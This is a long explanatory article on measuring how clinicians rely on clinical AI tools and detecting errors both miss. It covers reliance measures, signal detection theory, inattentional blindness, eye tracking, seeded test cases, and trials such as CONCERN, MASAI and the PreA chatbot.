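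The high figures for the ranked list are hard to interpret. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases with the list and four with the reasoning, so the two groups of radiologists didn't face the same set of errors. Nobody recorded the radiologists' own diagnoses before they saw GPT-4's output, either, and some would have made the same wrong diagnosis without it. A better experiment would show every group the same diagnoses, right and wrong, and change only the explanation.

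### Which measure suits which tool

The choice depends mainly on what the tool gives the clinician:

| Tool | Most suitable measure | What researchers must record |
|---|---|---|
| Image reader that gives a yes or no | RAIR and RSR | First judgement, final judgement and the right answer |
| Risk score | Weight of advice, separately for better and worse advice | Both estimates as numbers, and the patient's outcome |
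| Alert that appears unasked | How often clinicians act with the alert shown and hidden, for right and wrong alerts separately | Actions in a simulation that hides alerts at random |
| Tool with unequal costs of error, or one due for redesign | Reliance loss and discrimination loss | First judgements, the information clinicians had, and the cost of each error |
| Tool that clinicians use repeatedly | Change in reliance over a series of cases with feedback | Every decision in order, including cases with a repeated fault |

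A trust questionnaire is worth adding to any of these measures because it can help explain clinicians' behaviour. Two doctors may both ignore a tool, one because she distrusts it and the other because its advice comes too late, and the hospital would need to fix a different problem in each case. But a higher trust score alone could mean only that the tool is persuasive. AICare, for example, raised clinicians' confidence without a clear gain in accuracy.

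Language models are the hardest to fit into the table. Their written answers often contain several recommendations, and Raees and Papangelis note that there may be no single correct answer to compare them with. Researchers can still separately score the parts that affect the patient most, such as the diagnosis, the next test and the choice of drug. If a doctor switches to the model's correct diagnosis but keeps her own correct choice of drug when the model suggests a dangerous one, she has relied on it appropriately both times, which a single question about whether she accepted the answer would not show.

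## How to find what clinician and AI both miss

Reliance ratios count only disagreements, so they leave out shared misses, such as the 8 in the invented test of 200 cases. On a ward, where nobody has the correct answers, each of these misses would have looked like reassuring agreement. If several have a common cause, the hospital has a blind spot, a kind of case that both the clinician and the AI get wrong without either signalling a problem.

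### Where blind spots come from

The same cases may be hard for both the clinician and the AI. For example, a radiologist and the software that checks her work can both miss a faint lung nodule behind a rib. The overlap calculation shows whether shared misses happen more often than expected by chance, but not what the missed cases have in common.

An AI can also draw a clinician's attention away from something outside its task. Suppose a tool marks possible nodules on a chest scan, and the radiologist checks every mark but overlooks a mass in the breast. This isn't a shared miss if she would have found the mass without the tool. It doesn't lower the tool's measured accuracy either, because the tool isn't designed to detect breast cancer.

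Clinicians and AI can both miss rare conditions, because the AI has had few examples to learn from and the clinician may never have seen one. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) mentions a patient diagnosed with tuberculosis who died of undiagnosed lymphoma. The lymphoma may have been missed because the cancer cells looked like tuberculosis in a biopsy. An AI that had learned mostly from tuberculosis samples could easily make the same mistake.

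Each source calls for different cases and a different method:

| Source of the blind spot | Where to find cases | Method to start with |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that are hard for both | Earlier scans of patients whose disease came to light later | Overlap of errors, then eye tracking |
| Findings outside the AI's task | Scans with an unexpected second problem | Inattentional blindness test |
| Rare conditions | Disease registers and other hospitals' archives | Seeded cases |

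### What a test with no failures proves

Suppose the pair fails on a share *p* of some kind of case. The chance of getting through *n* such cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that would make this result less than 5% likely. The limit is

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. To rule out a failure rate of 1%, a tester therefore needs about 300 cases without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049). A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so 300 cases with one failure leave room for a true rate of 1.6%.

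Only cases where the disease is present can show how often the clinician and AI both miss it. Mammograms from healthy women, for example, provide no evidence about missed cancers. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, about three or four women in every 1,000 screened in North America have breast cancer, so a screening service would have to read 75,000 to 100,000 mammograms to come across 300 cancers.

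The rule is most useful for failures that should almost never happen, such as overlooking a collapsed lung. Radiologists miss far more than 1% of breast cancers, so a test of 300 cancers would turn up some misses, and the tester would divide those by 300 to estimate the miss rate.

### Choosing cases by what makes them hard

A low limit on the overall failure rate doesn't rule out a high failure rate for some patients. Suppose the clinician and AI together correctly identify 300 collapsed lungs in a row, but only 3 of the X-rays show a patient lying down, which makes a collapsed lung harder to see. Their failure rate for collapsed lungs in general is probably below 1%, but with only three successes for patients lying down, the rate for those patients could be as high as 63%.

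Testers therefore have to decide which kinds of difficulty matter and collect enough cases of each. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) lists several for mammograms, including dense tissue, a lesion near the edge of the image, and more than one finding in the same breast. For a sepsis score, the list might include a late lab result or a drug that keeps the heart rate down. Testers should collect the most cases of difficulties that affect both the AI and the clinician. Some will affect only the AI, such as an unfamiliar scanner, or only the clinician, such as tiredness at the end of a long shift.

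Testing ten kinds of difficulty with 300 cases each would take 3,000 cases, which few hospitals could manage. Thirty cases without a failure rule out a failure rate of about 10% or more, which may be enough where a miss does little harm.

Old records are a good place to look for shared misses. A tester can take patients who later turned out to have a disease, find earlier scans that a radiologist had read as clear, and run the AI on them. If disease is visible on a scan that the AI also clears, the case is a shared miss. Some of the cancers in Evans and colleagues' study came from such scans, though the researchers didn't use them to test an AI. The method finds only diseases that somebody eventually diagnosed. Hindsight also affects how many misses it finds, because a reviewer who knows where the tumour appeared will find more on the earlier scan. Evans and colleagues cite estimates of missed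 cancers ranging from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the reviewer knew about the later scan.

### When the reference standard has the same blind spot

A study can't count a shared miss if its reference standard is wrong about the same case. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a disease. The clinician or the AI flags 100 patients, including 16 of the 20, and both clear the other 900. If only the flagged patients get a biopsy, the study will record 16 cases of disease and no misses. The pair's measured sensitivity will be 100%, although its true sensitivity is 80%.

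An expert panel that looks at the same image as the clinician may overlook the same faint nodule, and if the panel has seen the AI's output, it may make the same error as the AI. A better reference standard uses different evidence, such as a more sensitive type of scan or several years of follow-up.

Testers should also check some of the patients whom both the clinician and the AI cleared. A random sample of 100 from the 900 would have only about a 38% chance of including any of the four missed patients, so testers should add cases of the kinds they suspect both miss. They should then arrange follow-up or a harmless scan for those patients.

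### Do testers need to know what the clinician was thinking?

Lana Tikhomirov, Carolyn Semmler and colleagues argued in The Lancet Digital Health in 2024 that research on clinical AI has neglected how clinicians think. The University of Adelaide's *Bridging the chasm between technology and clinicians* (2024) describes their argument, which draws on existing research rather than a new experiment.

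What clinicians and AI miss depends largely on cues, the features of a case that guide an expert's attention. With experience, clinicians learn which features are most informative. A nodule's brightness on a mammogram might suggest a particular type of tumour, and symptoms on the request form might make a radiologist more likely to find something. An AI may learn to use different cues, some with no medical meaning, such as a mark left by the scanner. A clinician and an AI can therefore give the same answer for different reasons, and a score for correct answers won't show when the cues they rely on will become unreliable.

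*Clinical Cognition in the Context of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarizes the paper's call to study the cognitive, environmental and neurophysiological aspects of decisions. Tikhomirov thinks hospitals should treat AI more like a drug than a device. In *Clinical artificial intelligence as a cognitive intervention*, Angioni and Di Bello make a similar comparison and recommend monitoring AI after release for effects on clinicians' thinking.

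Testers can search for blind spots by predicting them from the cues that radiologists and an AI use. If both rely on brightness to find tumours, a tester can predict that both will miss unusually dim ones. She could then collect images of dim tumours, or edit images to make pairs that differ only in brightness, and check whether both are less accurate on the dim ones. To test a cue that only the radiologist sees, she could give half the radiologists a request form that mentions a symptom and the other half a form that omits it.

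A hospital may be able to judge a tool's safety from outcomes alone. If nurses miss one deteriorating patient in ten without the tool and one in five with it, the hospital should switch it off, whatever the nurses were thinking. Regulators can likewise approve or reject a drug on trial results without fully understanding how it works.

The reply seems right for a decision about cases like those in the test. But blind spots are often in cases that nobody thought to test, and knowing which cues people use helps to predict where those are. It also helps to fix them. Hults and colleagues note that the reason for a miss makes no difference to the patient but may matter to anyone trying to prevent the next one. So studies of clinicians' thinking are best used to choose new test cases and safeguards, and are a poor substitute for counting errors.

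### Signal detection theory

A clinician can miss disease because she can't tell sick patients from healthy ones or because she is reluctant to call anyone sick. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that each case gives her an impression, that this impression tends to be stronger when disease is present, and that she reports disease when its strength passes a certain level, called her criterion.

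The method needs cases with and without disease. The tester counts hits (the share of diseased cases called diseased) and false alarms (the share of healthy cases called diseased), and converts each to a *z* score, its position on a bell curve in standard deviations. Sensitivity in this theory, written *d*′, measures how well the clinician tells the two groups apart, which is not the same as the share of sick patients she finds. The criterion, *c*, measures how reluctant she is to call disease:

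$$d'=z(\text{hits})-z(\text{false alarms})\qquad c=-\frac{z(\text{hits})+z(\text{false alarms})}{2}$$

Suppose radiologists read 100 scans with disease and 100 without. Later they read the same scans again, but with every scan the tester shows a message that the AI has found nothing. The share of scans with disease that they correctly flag falls from 80% to 60%, and the share of scans without disease that they wrongly flag falls from 20% to 8%.

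Without the message, *d*′ is 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68 and *c* is 0. With it, *d*′ is 0.25 − (−1.41) = 1.66 and *c* is −(0.25 − 1.41)/2 = 0.58. The last row of the table shows what a real loss of ability might have looked like:

| Reading | Hits | False alarms | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the message | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| With "no findings" | 60% | 8% | 1.66 | 0.58 |
| If radiologists had become worse at seeing disease | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |

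The radiologists still see disease about as well as before, but they now want stronger evidence before they report it. Practice at spotting nodules probably wouldn't help much, but it might help to change the message or tell them how often the AI misses a nodule.

The change still does harm, because 20 more of the 100 patients with disease leave without a diagnosis. But it may be rational. An ideal reader would raise her criterion this much if the odds of disease fell by a factor of about 2.6 (*e* raised to the power of *d*′ × *c*), and they could easily fall that much when a good tool flags nothing. The radiologists had no way of knowing that the message in this experiment was uninformative. To judge whether radiologists are too easily reassured in practice, a tester would have to compare the shift in their criterion with how much the odds fall when the real tool flags nothing.

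The formulas are accurate only if impressions of healthy and diseased cases vary equally around their averages. Otherwise, a change of criterion alone can look like a change in *d*′. The estimates are also imprecise. With 100 healthy and 100 diseased scans, the 95% interval for a *d*′ of 1.68 is about 1.68 ± 0.4. And if the reference standard lists a patient as healthy when both clinician and AI missed the disease, the clinician's miss counts as a correct answer.

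### Why people miss what they rarely see

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in 100 did. People may stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, require stronger evidence before reporting a target, or both.

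Researchers measure the effect in clinicians by giving them the same cases twice, once where disease is common and once where it is rare. Evans and colleagues did this at a Boston hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, and each case went to one radiologist. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session, knowing it was a study.

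| | In normal work (about 1% with cancer) | In the laboratory (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women wrongly flagged | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers in normal work. All six laboratory readers found seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 were visible.

Applying signal detection theory to the published percentages gives *c* = 0.16 in normal work and −0.28 in the laboratory, which fits the idea that radiologists were more reluctant to call cancer when it was rare. But it also gives a lower *d*′ in normal work, about 1.4 compared with 1.8. Chance could explain this difference, and an earlier laboratory study found no effect of rarity on how well radiologists told cancers from healthy scans.

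The two settings differed in more than the rarity of cancer. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, because radiologists should try harder for patients they believe are real. But a radiologist who knows researchers are scoring her may still look more carefully. Either way, a study in which half the patients have the disease can make clinicians seem much better at detecting it than they are at work.

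This is a problem for anyone testing clinicians with AI, because the easiest way to get enough cases with wrong advice is to make both disease and errors common. Kunar's own experiments were a compromise. Twenty people looked at 1,000 mammogram images in each condition, 100 of which showed a cancer. Software marked 60 of the cancers correctly, put its mark in the wrong place on 20 and left 20 unmarked. In earlier experiments of this kind, people missed many more cancers when the mark was wrong or absent than when they had no software.

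Kunar found that people missed fewer cancers overall when they searched the image before seeing the marks, with no increase in false alarms. When the marks were optional, people viewed them in only 34% of cases. But the participants were untrained volunteers, and the researchers had pasted in images of just four cancers. Kunar also cites an eye-movement study in which people searched less of an image if they knew that marks would follow, so the order that helped in this experiment may also make people search less thoroughly.

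The effect is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies, and only inserting short runs of common targets with feedback improved detection. This also increased false alarms.

### Findings that nobody asked about

Inattentional blindness is failing to notice something fully visible but unexpected while concentrating on something else. The best-known medical example is *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), by Drew, Võ and Wolfe. They asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, and put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 (83%) didn't report it, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it.

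Missing a gorilla harms nobody, but Hults and colleagues describe a more relevant experiment, in which 50 radiologists looked for lung nodules in seven chest scans. The last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Of the radiologists, 66% missed the mass and 30% missed the swollen nodes.

To find out whether an AI makes this worse, a tester could adapt the design:

1. Randomly assign radiologists to search a series of scans for lung nodules with or without an AI that marks them.
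2. Put an important finding outside the AI's task into the last scan, without warning.
3. Ask everyone afterwards whether they noticed anything else, before naming the finding.
4. Compare the share who noticed it in each group.

Surgical displays provide the closest evidence. In an experiment that Hults and colleagues review, 32 surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model of a patient's head. For 15 of them, the display drew the outlines of hidden arteries and nerves over the picture. The outlines helped them steer accurately, but only 1 of the 15 noticed either a loose screw or an optic nerve in a dangerous position, compared with 12 of the 17 who had an ordinary display. A study of 73 surgeons and trainees who only watched a video found no such difference, perhaps because they didn't have to handle the equipment. Such outlines may therefore do the most harm when the surgeon is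 already busy.

The method's biggest limit is that it works only once per person. Anyone who has noticed a hidden gorilla, or heard the question about it, will look for the next one. Because each radiologist gives only one answer, a tester would need about 150 per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 34% to 20% in the share who notice the object. Telling radiologists that a mass might appear would allow more trials, but the test would then measure how well they divide their attention instead of whether they notice something unexpected.

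Experience doesn't reliably prevent people from missing the unexpected. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla in a fingerprint, probably because experts are better at filtering out what is irrelevant to the task. Yet Hults and colleagues cite a simulated traffic stop in which 33% of experienced police officers overlooked a gun on the dashboard, compared with 58% of trainees. Experience may help when the unexpected thing is relevant to the job, as a gun is to a police officer.

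The same test can work for AI that writes text. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) had physicians interpret four written radiology reports, one of which contained either a misplaced examination finding or a line from the television series *Doctor Who*. A tester could hide an important finding in a patient's notes and check whether doctors who read only an AI's summary miss it.

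### Where clinicians look when the AI is wrong

Eye tracking can help to explain why a radiologist missed a tumour. If she never looked at it, her search was incomplete. If she looked at it and moved on, she either didn't recognise it or decided it was harmless. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites evidence that incomplete search accounts for more than a third of radiologists' misses. When an AI has also left the tumour unmarked, eye tracking can help to show whether the AI's marks drew her attention elsewhere or the lack of a mark reassured her about something she had seen.

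In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) used the method in a mock intensive-care room with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Thirty-eight physicians each assessed six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor. They could then change their doses after seeing recommendations that were presented as an AI's but made up by the researchers. Four of the recommendations were safe and two were unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses.

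The physicians also said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe ones and 29% of the safe ones. (The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, which includes physicians who only asked for a senior opinion.) Treating stopped unsafe advice as hits and stopped safe advice as false alarms gives a *d*′ of 1.5, so they were fairly good at telling the two apart. They would still have let about one unsafe recommendation in six go ahead. If only 2% of a real tool's advice were unsafe, about 94% of the recommendations they stopped would be safe at these rates.

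The eye-tracking glasses worked for only 19 of the 38 physicians. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that these physicians' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when its advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. When the advice was unsafe, they didn't look significantly more at the AI's four explanations, or look back more at the chart and monitor. How useful they said each explanation was had no relation to how much they looked at it.

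Physicians didn't look back, which Festor and colleagues take as a sign that they didn't investigate why the advice might be wrong. That is possible, but the physicians had just examined the patient and chosen a dose, so they may not have needed to check further when a recommendation was wildly wrong. A subtler error would make a better test, because a physician would have to go back to the chart to catch it. The result for explanations is also weak, because the sample was too small to detect a modest difference and each patient's explanations were identical for safe and unsafe advice, so reading them more closely might not have exposed the error.

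Eye tracking shows where clinicians look, but not whether they understand what they see, since radiologists looked straight at the gorilla and still missed it. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* recommends using eye tracking alongside measures of the final decision. For a hospital, it makes most sense after a test has found a kind of case that clinicians and AI both miss. Tracking the eyes of a few dozen clinicians on those cases may show what to change. Showing people where they looked is unlikely to be enough, since feedback on eye movements didn't improve their searches.

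### Seeded cases

Airport security screeners, like radiologists who screen for cancer, rarely see what they are looking for. Some airports use software that adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. Seeded cases in medicine work the same way. Testers place a case with a known answer among ordinary ones to see whether somebody catches it.

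Evans and colleagues gave each old mammogram a false name, date of birth and patient number, then added it to a batch of new scans that radiologists would read hours or days after they were taken. They added the test cases slowly enough that the share of all cases with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a test case. If a radiologist tried to report one as abnormal, a message revealed that it was a test.

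To test an AI tool, the hospital would run each seeded case through it as usual and record both the tool's output and the clinician's decision. The hospital could choose cases that the AI is known to miss, because no patient is waiting for treatment. The method also tests clinicians when errors are rare and they believe the work is real, which no laboratory study can do.

The drawback is the small number of cases. Fifteen misses out of 50 cancers give a 95% interval of about 19% to 44% for the miss rate. At 50 cancers every nine months, collecting 300 would take four and a half years, and the hospital might have replaced its AI several times by then. Several hospitals could share a set of cases, but each would have to check that its own scanners and software handled them normally.

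### The ethics of testing clinicians during real care

Seeding involves deception, so clinicians should agree to it beforehand. The radiologists in Boston gave written consent to take part in the study, which the hospital's ethics board approved. They didn't know which cases were tests, because the method wouldn't have worked if they had. A hospital should also remove anything that identifies the patients whose old scans become test cases, and either ask their permission or have an ethics board decide that it isn't needed.

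The strongest objection to seeded cases is that they may harm real patients. A hundred extra mammograms over nine months take very little time to read, but a false sepsis alert could pull a nurse away from someone who is dying. Hospitals should therefore limit seeded cases to work that can wait, such as screening, and use simulation to test emergency care. They also have to keep seeded cases out of the official records and stop them from setting off real work, such as a phone call to a patient who doesn't exist.

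Choosing test cases that the AI gets wrong carries a further risk. An obvious error could leave a radiologist distrusting the AI, and she could then dismiss a correct warning about a real patient's cancer. The hospital would reduce this risk by explaining soon afterwards that it picked the case because the AI fails on it, which might also teach her something useful about the tool. Telling her about test cases in which she missed a cancer matters even more, although this feedback may make her flag more healthy women for a while.

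Clinicians will also want to know who sees their scores. In the Boston study, each radiologist saw about eight test cases, half of them cancers on average, which is far too few to judge anyone's competence. If managers used the results for discipline, staff would have reason to look for the fake patients instead of reading normally. Reporting results for the whole department would be fairer and more accurate.

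A hospital that seeds test cases also has to decide in advance what it will do about a bad result. If its radiologists and AI both miss a third of one kind of tumour, some recent patients given the all-clear probably have such a tumour. The hospital would have to recheck the recent scans that were read as clear, and it should have the staff and money to do so before it seeds the first case.

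## Whether test results hold in practice and over time

The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study missed a much larger share of cancers in their normal work than in the laboratory. Nearly all the evidence on how clinicians respond to an AI's mistakes comes from laboratories, vignettes and simulations, so it matters a great deal whether clinicians behave the same way with patients.

### Why a clinician may decide differently in a test

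*Assessing reader performance in radiology, an imperfect science*, which draws on breast screening, lists four differences between test sets and practice: how closely readers are watched, the artificial setting, oversimplified answers, and how common disease is. Experiments on AI usually differ from practice in a fifth way, because they include far more AI errors than a real tool would make.

These differences can bias results in either direction. A doctor who knows that researchers will mark her answers may check the AI's advice more carefully than usual, or less carefully because no patient will suffer if she is wrong. She also works without the pharmacist who would question a dose in practice, so a wrong answer in a vignette may overstate the harm to a patient. Researchers therefore can't correct a laboratory result by subtracting a standard amount.

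Where a test takes place may matter less than its other conditions. In *Radiologist Self-training*, 335 Australian radiologists read sets of test mammograms either at a workshop or at their workplace. The two groups performed about equally well overall, though both knew that it was a test.

Most experiments also stop at the diagnosis, although a real doctor could order another test. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* asked emergency physicians whether they would order a CT scan for a possible collapsed lung. In subtle cases, an AI alert led them to say they would order a scan for about two-thirds of the collapsed lungs they had first missed. But they only stated their intentions and didn't have to find an available scanner. The AI was also right in every case, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the study can't show what physicians would do when the AI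 is wrong.

### Mammograms read in the clinic and again in a study

The question goes back at least to *The "laboratory" effect* (2008). Nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others new to them. They had done better on average in the clinic, and had differed less from one another there.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, had ten expert readers in Australia each reread 200 mammograms from their own past work. Sensitivity seemed higher in the test than in the clinic, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Two earlier studies had found higher sensitivity in the clinic, and Soh and colleagues suggest this was because clinic readers had extra images or computer-aided detection that the test left out.

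The choice of cases could also explain the study's result. Each set was meant to contain ten cancers the reader had caught in the clinic and ten the reader had missed, which fixed clinical sensitivity on these cases at around 50%. A reader who normally finds most cancers would probably do better than that on a second attempt, wherever it took place.

The study is more informative about consistency. Agreement between readers' decisions in the clinic and in the test was 0.69 to 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. When five other readers read one set twice under identical conditions, agreement between their first and second readings was 0.77. Much of the disagreement between clinic and test was therefore the ordinary inconsistency of people reading the same image twice. Agreement between clinic and test was lowest when readers in the test did not have the patients' earlier mammograms.

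Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, added an AI. They took 758 Swedish screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, and compared the original decisions with those of three radiologists who read the images for the study, first without AI and at least six weeks later with it:

| Who read the mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
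|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists, in normal screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |

The researchers think that the study radiologists gradually realised how many of the women had cancer and became readier to recall women. That is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because a change in readiness alone would not have changed *d*′. By the signal detection formulas, *d*′ was about 2.4 in normal screening and 1.3 in the study without AI. The study radiologists were also different people from those who did the normal screening, and they lacked the biopsy history and earlier images that can help a reader tell a new lump from an old one.

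A laboratory study may get even the direction of an AI's effect wrong if it changes how clinicians behave without the AI. With AI, the study radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed without it, so the software seemed to make them worse at finding cancer. But the software's threshold came from normal screening, where radiologists recall few healthy women, and it led the study radiologists to read more like their colleagues in the clinic. Radiologists who already read that way might have gained from it. In the MASAI trial of real screening, sensitivity was higher with AI than without, though MASAI also used the software to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram.

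Test sets do better at ranking people. Chen and James (2020), in *The Relationship between Mammography Readers' Real-Life Performance*, compared 452 English readers' scores on a national test with their results in actual screening. Readers whose test scores identified them as poor performers found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 7.9 for the others. A hospital might similarly trust a simulation to show which of two alert displays is safer, while doubting the error rates it gives for each. That is a guess, because a test that ranks readers correctly won't necessarily rank displays correctly.

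### Trials with real patients

CONCERN is an early-warning system that calculates a patient's risk score every hour from patterns in nurses' records. A worried nurse checks a patient more often and writes more notes, sometimes before the vital signs change. *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, a press release from Columbia University Irving Medical Center, which led the trial, reports the results for more than 60,000 patients over a year. The researchers randomised clusters of patients rather than individuals. With CONCERN, the risk of death was over 35% lower and the average stay was more than half a day shorter.

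Those are outcomes that patients care about, and very few studies of clinical AI have measured them. Patients monitored by CONCERN were about 25% more likely to move to intensive care, presumably because staff acted on the scores. This is the closest result to a measure of decisions, but the release doesn't report how many of the extra transfers were necessary, or what staff did when a deteriorating patient had a low score.

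That second gap matters especially for this system. If a low score reassured a nurse and she checked the patient less often, the software would have fewer signs of concern to work with, and the next score might be low too. Nothing in the results suggests this happened, but a fall in average deaths wouldn't rule it out.

In MASAI, the main decision was whether to recall a woman for more tests. Sánchez reports that in an early analysis radiologists recalled 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without, and that in the full trial a larger share of the recalled women had cancer when radiologists used AI. In the latest results, there were 12% fewer interval cancers (those diagnosed between screening rounds) with AI, with a 95% interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. From this, the researchers concluded that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse. Fewer of the interval cancers were invasive (75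 with AI, 89 without) or had reached stage T2 or higher (38 with AI, 48 without), which is encouraging if it isn't due to chance. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers found with AI would never have caused harm.

Random assignment is very valuable here because clinicians' choices about when to use the AI can bias the comparison. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a project without random assignment, in which radiologists could see the AI's initial verdict before they chose which software to open. Some read all the mammograms tagged as normal with the AI viewer, then switched to other software for the rest. A simple comparison would have compared a group of mostly healthy women with a group that had many more cancers. The researchers learned about this practice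 by talking to the radiologists, and changed their analysis.

A good result in a trial may shrink in routine use. Sánchez cites a randomised trial of 685 colonoscopy patients in which software that marks polyps raised the share of patients found to have at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed the use of such software in three Norwegian clinics. The share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm went from 29.7% to 31.5%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Less experienced endoscopists improved, from 31.9% to 39.5%, but experienced ones didn't. The two studies' results differ partly because the randomised trial's gains were mainly in small adenomas, many of which the Norwegian measure leaves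 out. But Pedersen and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of non-randomised studies that found no benefit in everyday practice.

### Language models in live consultations

Trials of language models with real patients are still rare. The Kenyan trial that Ranji cites found no difference in treatment failure. A trial in China also looked for signs that the AI influenced doctors' decisions.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot called PreA with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two busy hospitals. About a third of the patients used PreA alone before seeing the specialist, a third used it with help from staff, and a third didn't use it. Those who used it described their symptoms for about three and a half minutes. PreA then wrote a report with a history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialist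 spent about 15 seconds reading the report.

Consultations were shorter when patients had used PreA alone (3.14 minutes, compared with 4.41). Doctors rated PreA's reports 3.69 out of 5 for helping to coordinate care and the usual reports 1.73, but this was a weak comparison because the usual reports gave only the patient's age and sex. Patients who had used PreA found it easier to communicate with the doctor, but they knew which group they were in.

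Nobody checked whether the diagnoses were right or whether the patients got better. The doctor may have saved 76 seconds because she had a good history and went straight to the important questions, or because she accepted the AI's account and asked too few questions.

### Could the PreA researchers have detected the AI's influence?

Tao and colleagues looked for signs that doctors were adopting the AI's conclusions. They took 576 sets of doctors' notes from patients who had used PreA and 300 from patients who hadn't, and trained software on two-thirds of them to tell the two groups apart. On the remaining third, the software did no better than chance (F1 score 0.57, *P* = 0.81). The researchers call this "compelling evidence" that doctors did not directly adopt the AI's content.

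F1 combines the share of PreA notes that the software identifies with the share of notes it labels as PreA that are PreA notes.

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{true positives}}{2\times\text{true positives}+\text{false positives}+\text{false negatives}}$$

The final third would have held about 192 PreA notes and 100 others. Tossing a coin for each note would, on average, correctly pick out 96 of the PreA notes and wrongly pick 50 of the others, for an F1 of 192/(192 + 50 + 96) = 0.57, so the software did no better than a coin toss. (The paper prints the F1 formula without the 2 in the numerator, but that version can't exceed 0.5, so a score of 0.57 would be impossible.)

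The AI could still have had some influence. Suppose PreA changed the doctor's decision for 5% of patients and left an unmistakable trace in each of those notes. Software that spotted every trace and guessed at the rest would score 0.59. That rise of 0.02 is the smallest difference the researchers had decided to count, but chance alone moves the score by about 0.03 in either direction. Roughly one PreA note in five would need such a trace for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the influence.

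If the AI did influence diagnoses, the effect would be hard to spot in doctors' notes. If a doctor writes "gastritis" because the AI suggested it, when she would otherwise have written "ulcer", her note looks like any other note about gastritis. If the AI pushed some patients' diagnoses one way and others' the opposite way, the overall mix might not change. The researchers also compared the number of diagnoses, tests and treatments in each group and found no significant difference, but a wrong diagnosis adds as much to the count as a right one.

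Two features of the trial made it even less likely that a difference would appear. The researchers had doctors read the report on the patient's phone so that nobody could paste it into the notes, where pasted text would have been the most obvious trace of the report. In roughly a quarter to a third of cases, the doctor also left the relevant part of the notes blank.

Other results from the same trial give some reason to doubt that doctors ignored PreA. Of the 111 specialists, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. When doctors wrote down a diagnosis, it agreed with PreA's more than 90% of the time. They may have agreed because PreA was usually right or because they had just read its answer, and the trial can't separate the two explanations. A wholesale change in how doctors wrote about their patients is unlikely, though, given the test of the notes.

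A slightly changed design would give a much better answer. Every patient could talk to PreA, but doctors would see the report for only a random half of them. Researchers could then count how often doctors repeated PreA's mistakes with the report and how often they made the same mistakes without it, as the Madrid researchers did in their simulated consultations. Patients whose doctors didn't see the report would get the care they get now.

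### How a successful trial can miss a rare harm

A trial like CONCERN's compares total deaths between groups, so it measures the number of patients a tool saves minus the number it harms. In a hypothetical trial with 30,000 patients in each group, 600 in each would die under usual care. The tool prevents 150 of those deaths but causes 20 others, so 470 patients in its group die. The researchers correctly report 22% fewer deaths, but they can't identify the 20 patients the tool harmed because no record shows which of the 470 would have survived without it.

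The hospital should probably keep using this tool. But if the 20 deaths have a common cause, such as a drug that hides the signs the tool relies on, and somebody knew about it, the hospital could prevent most of them and still keep the tool's benefit.

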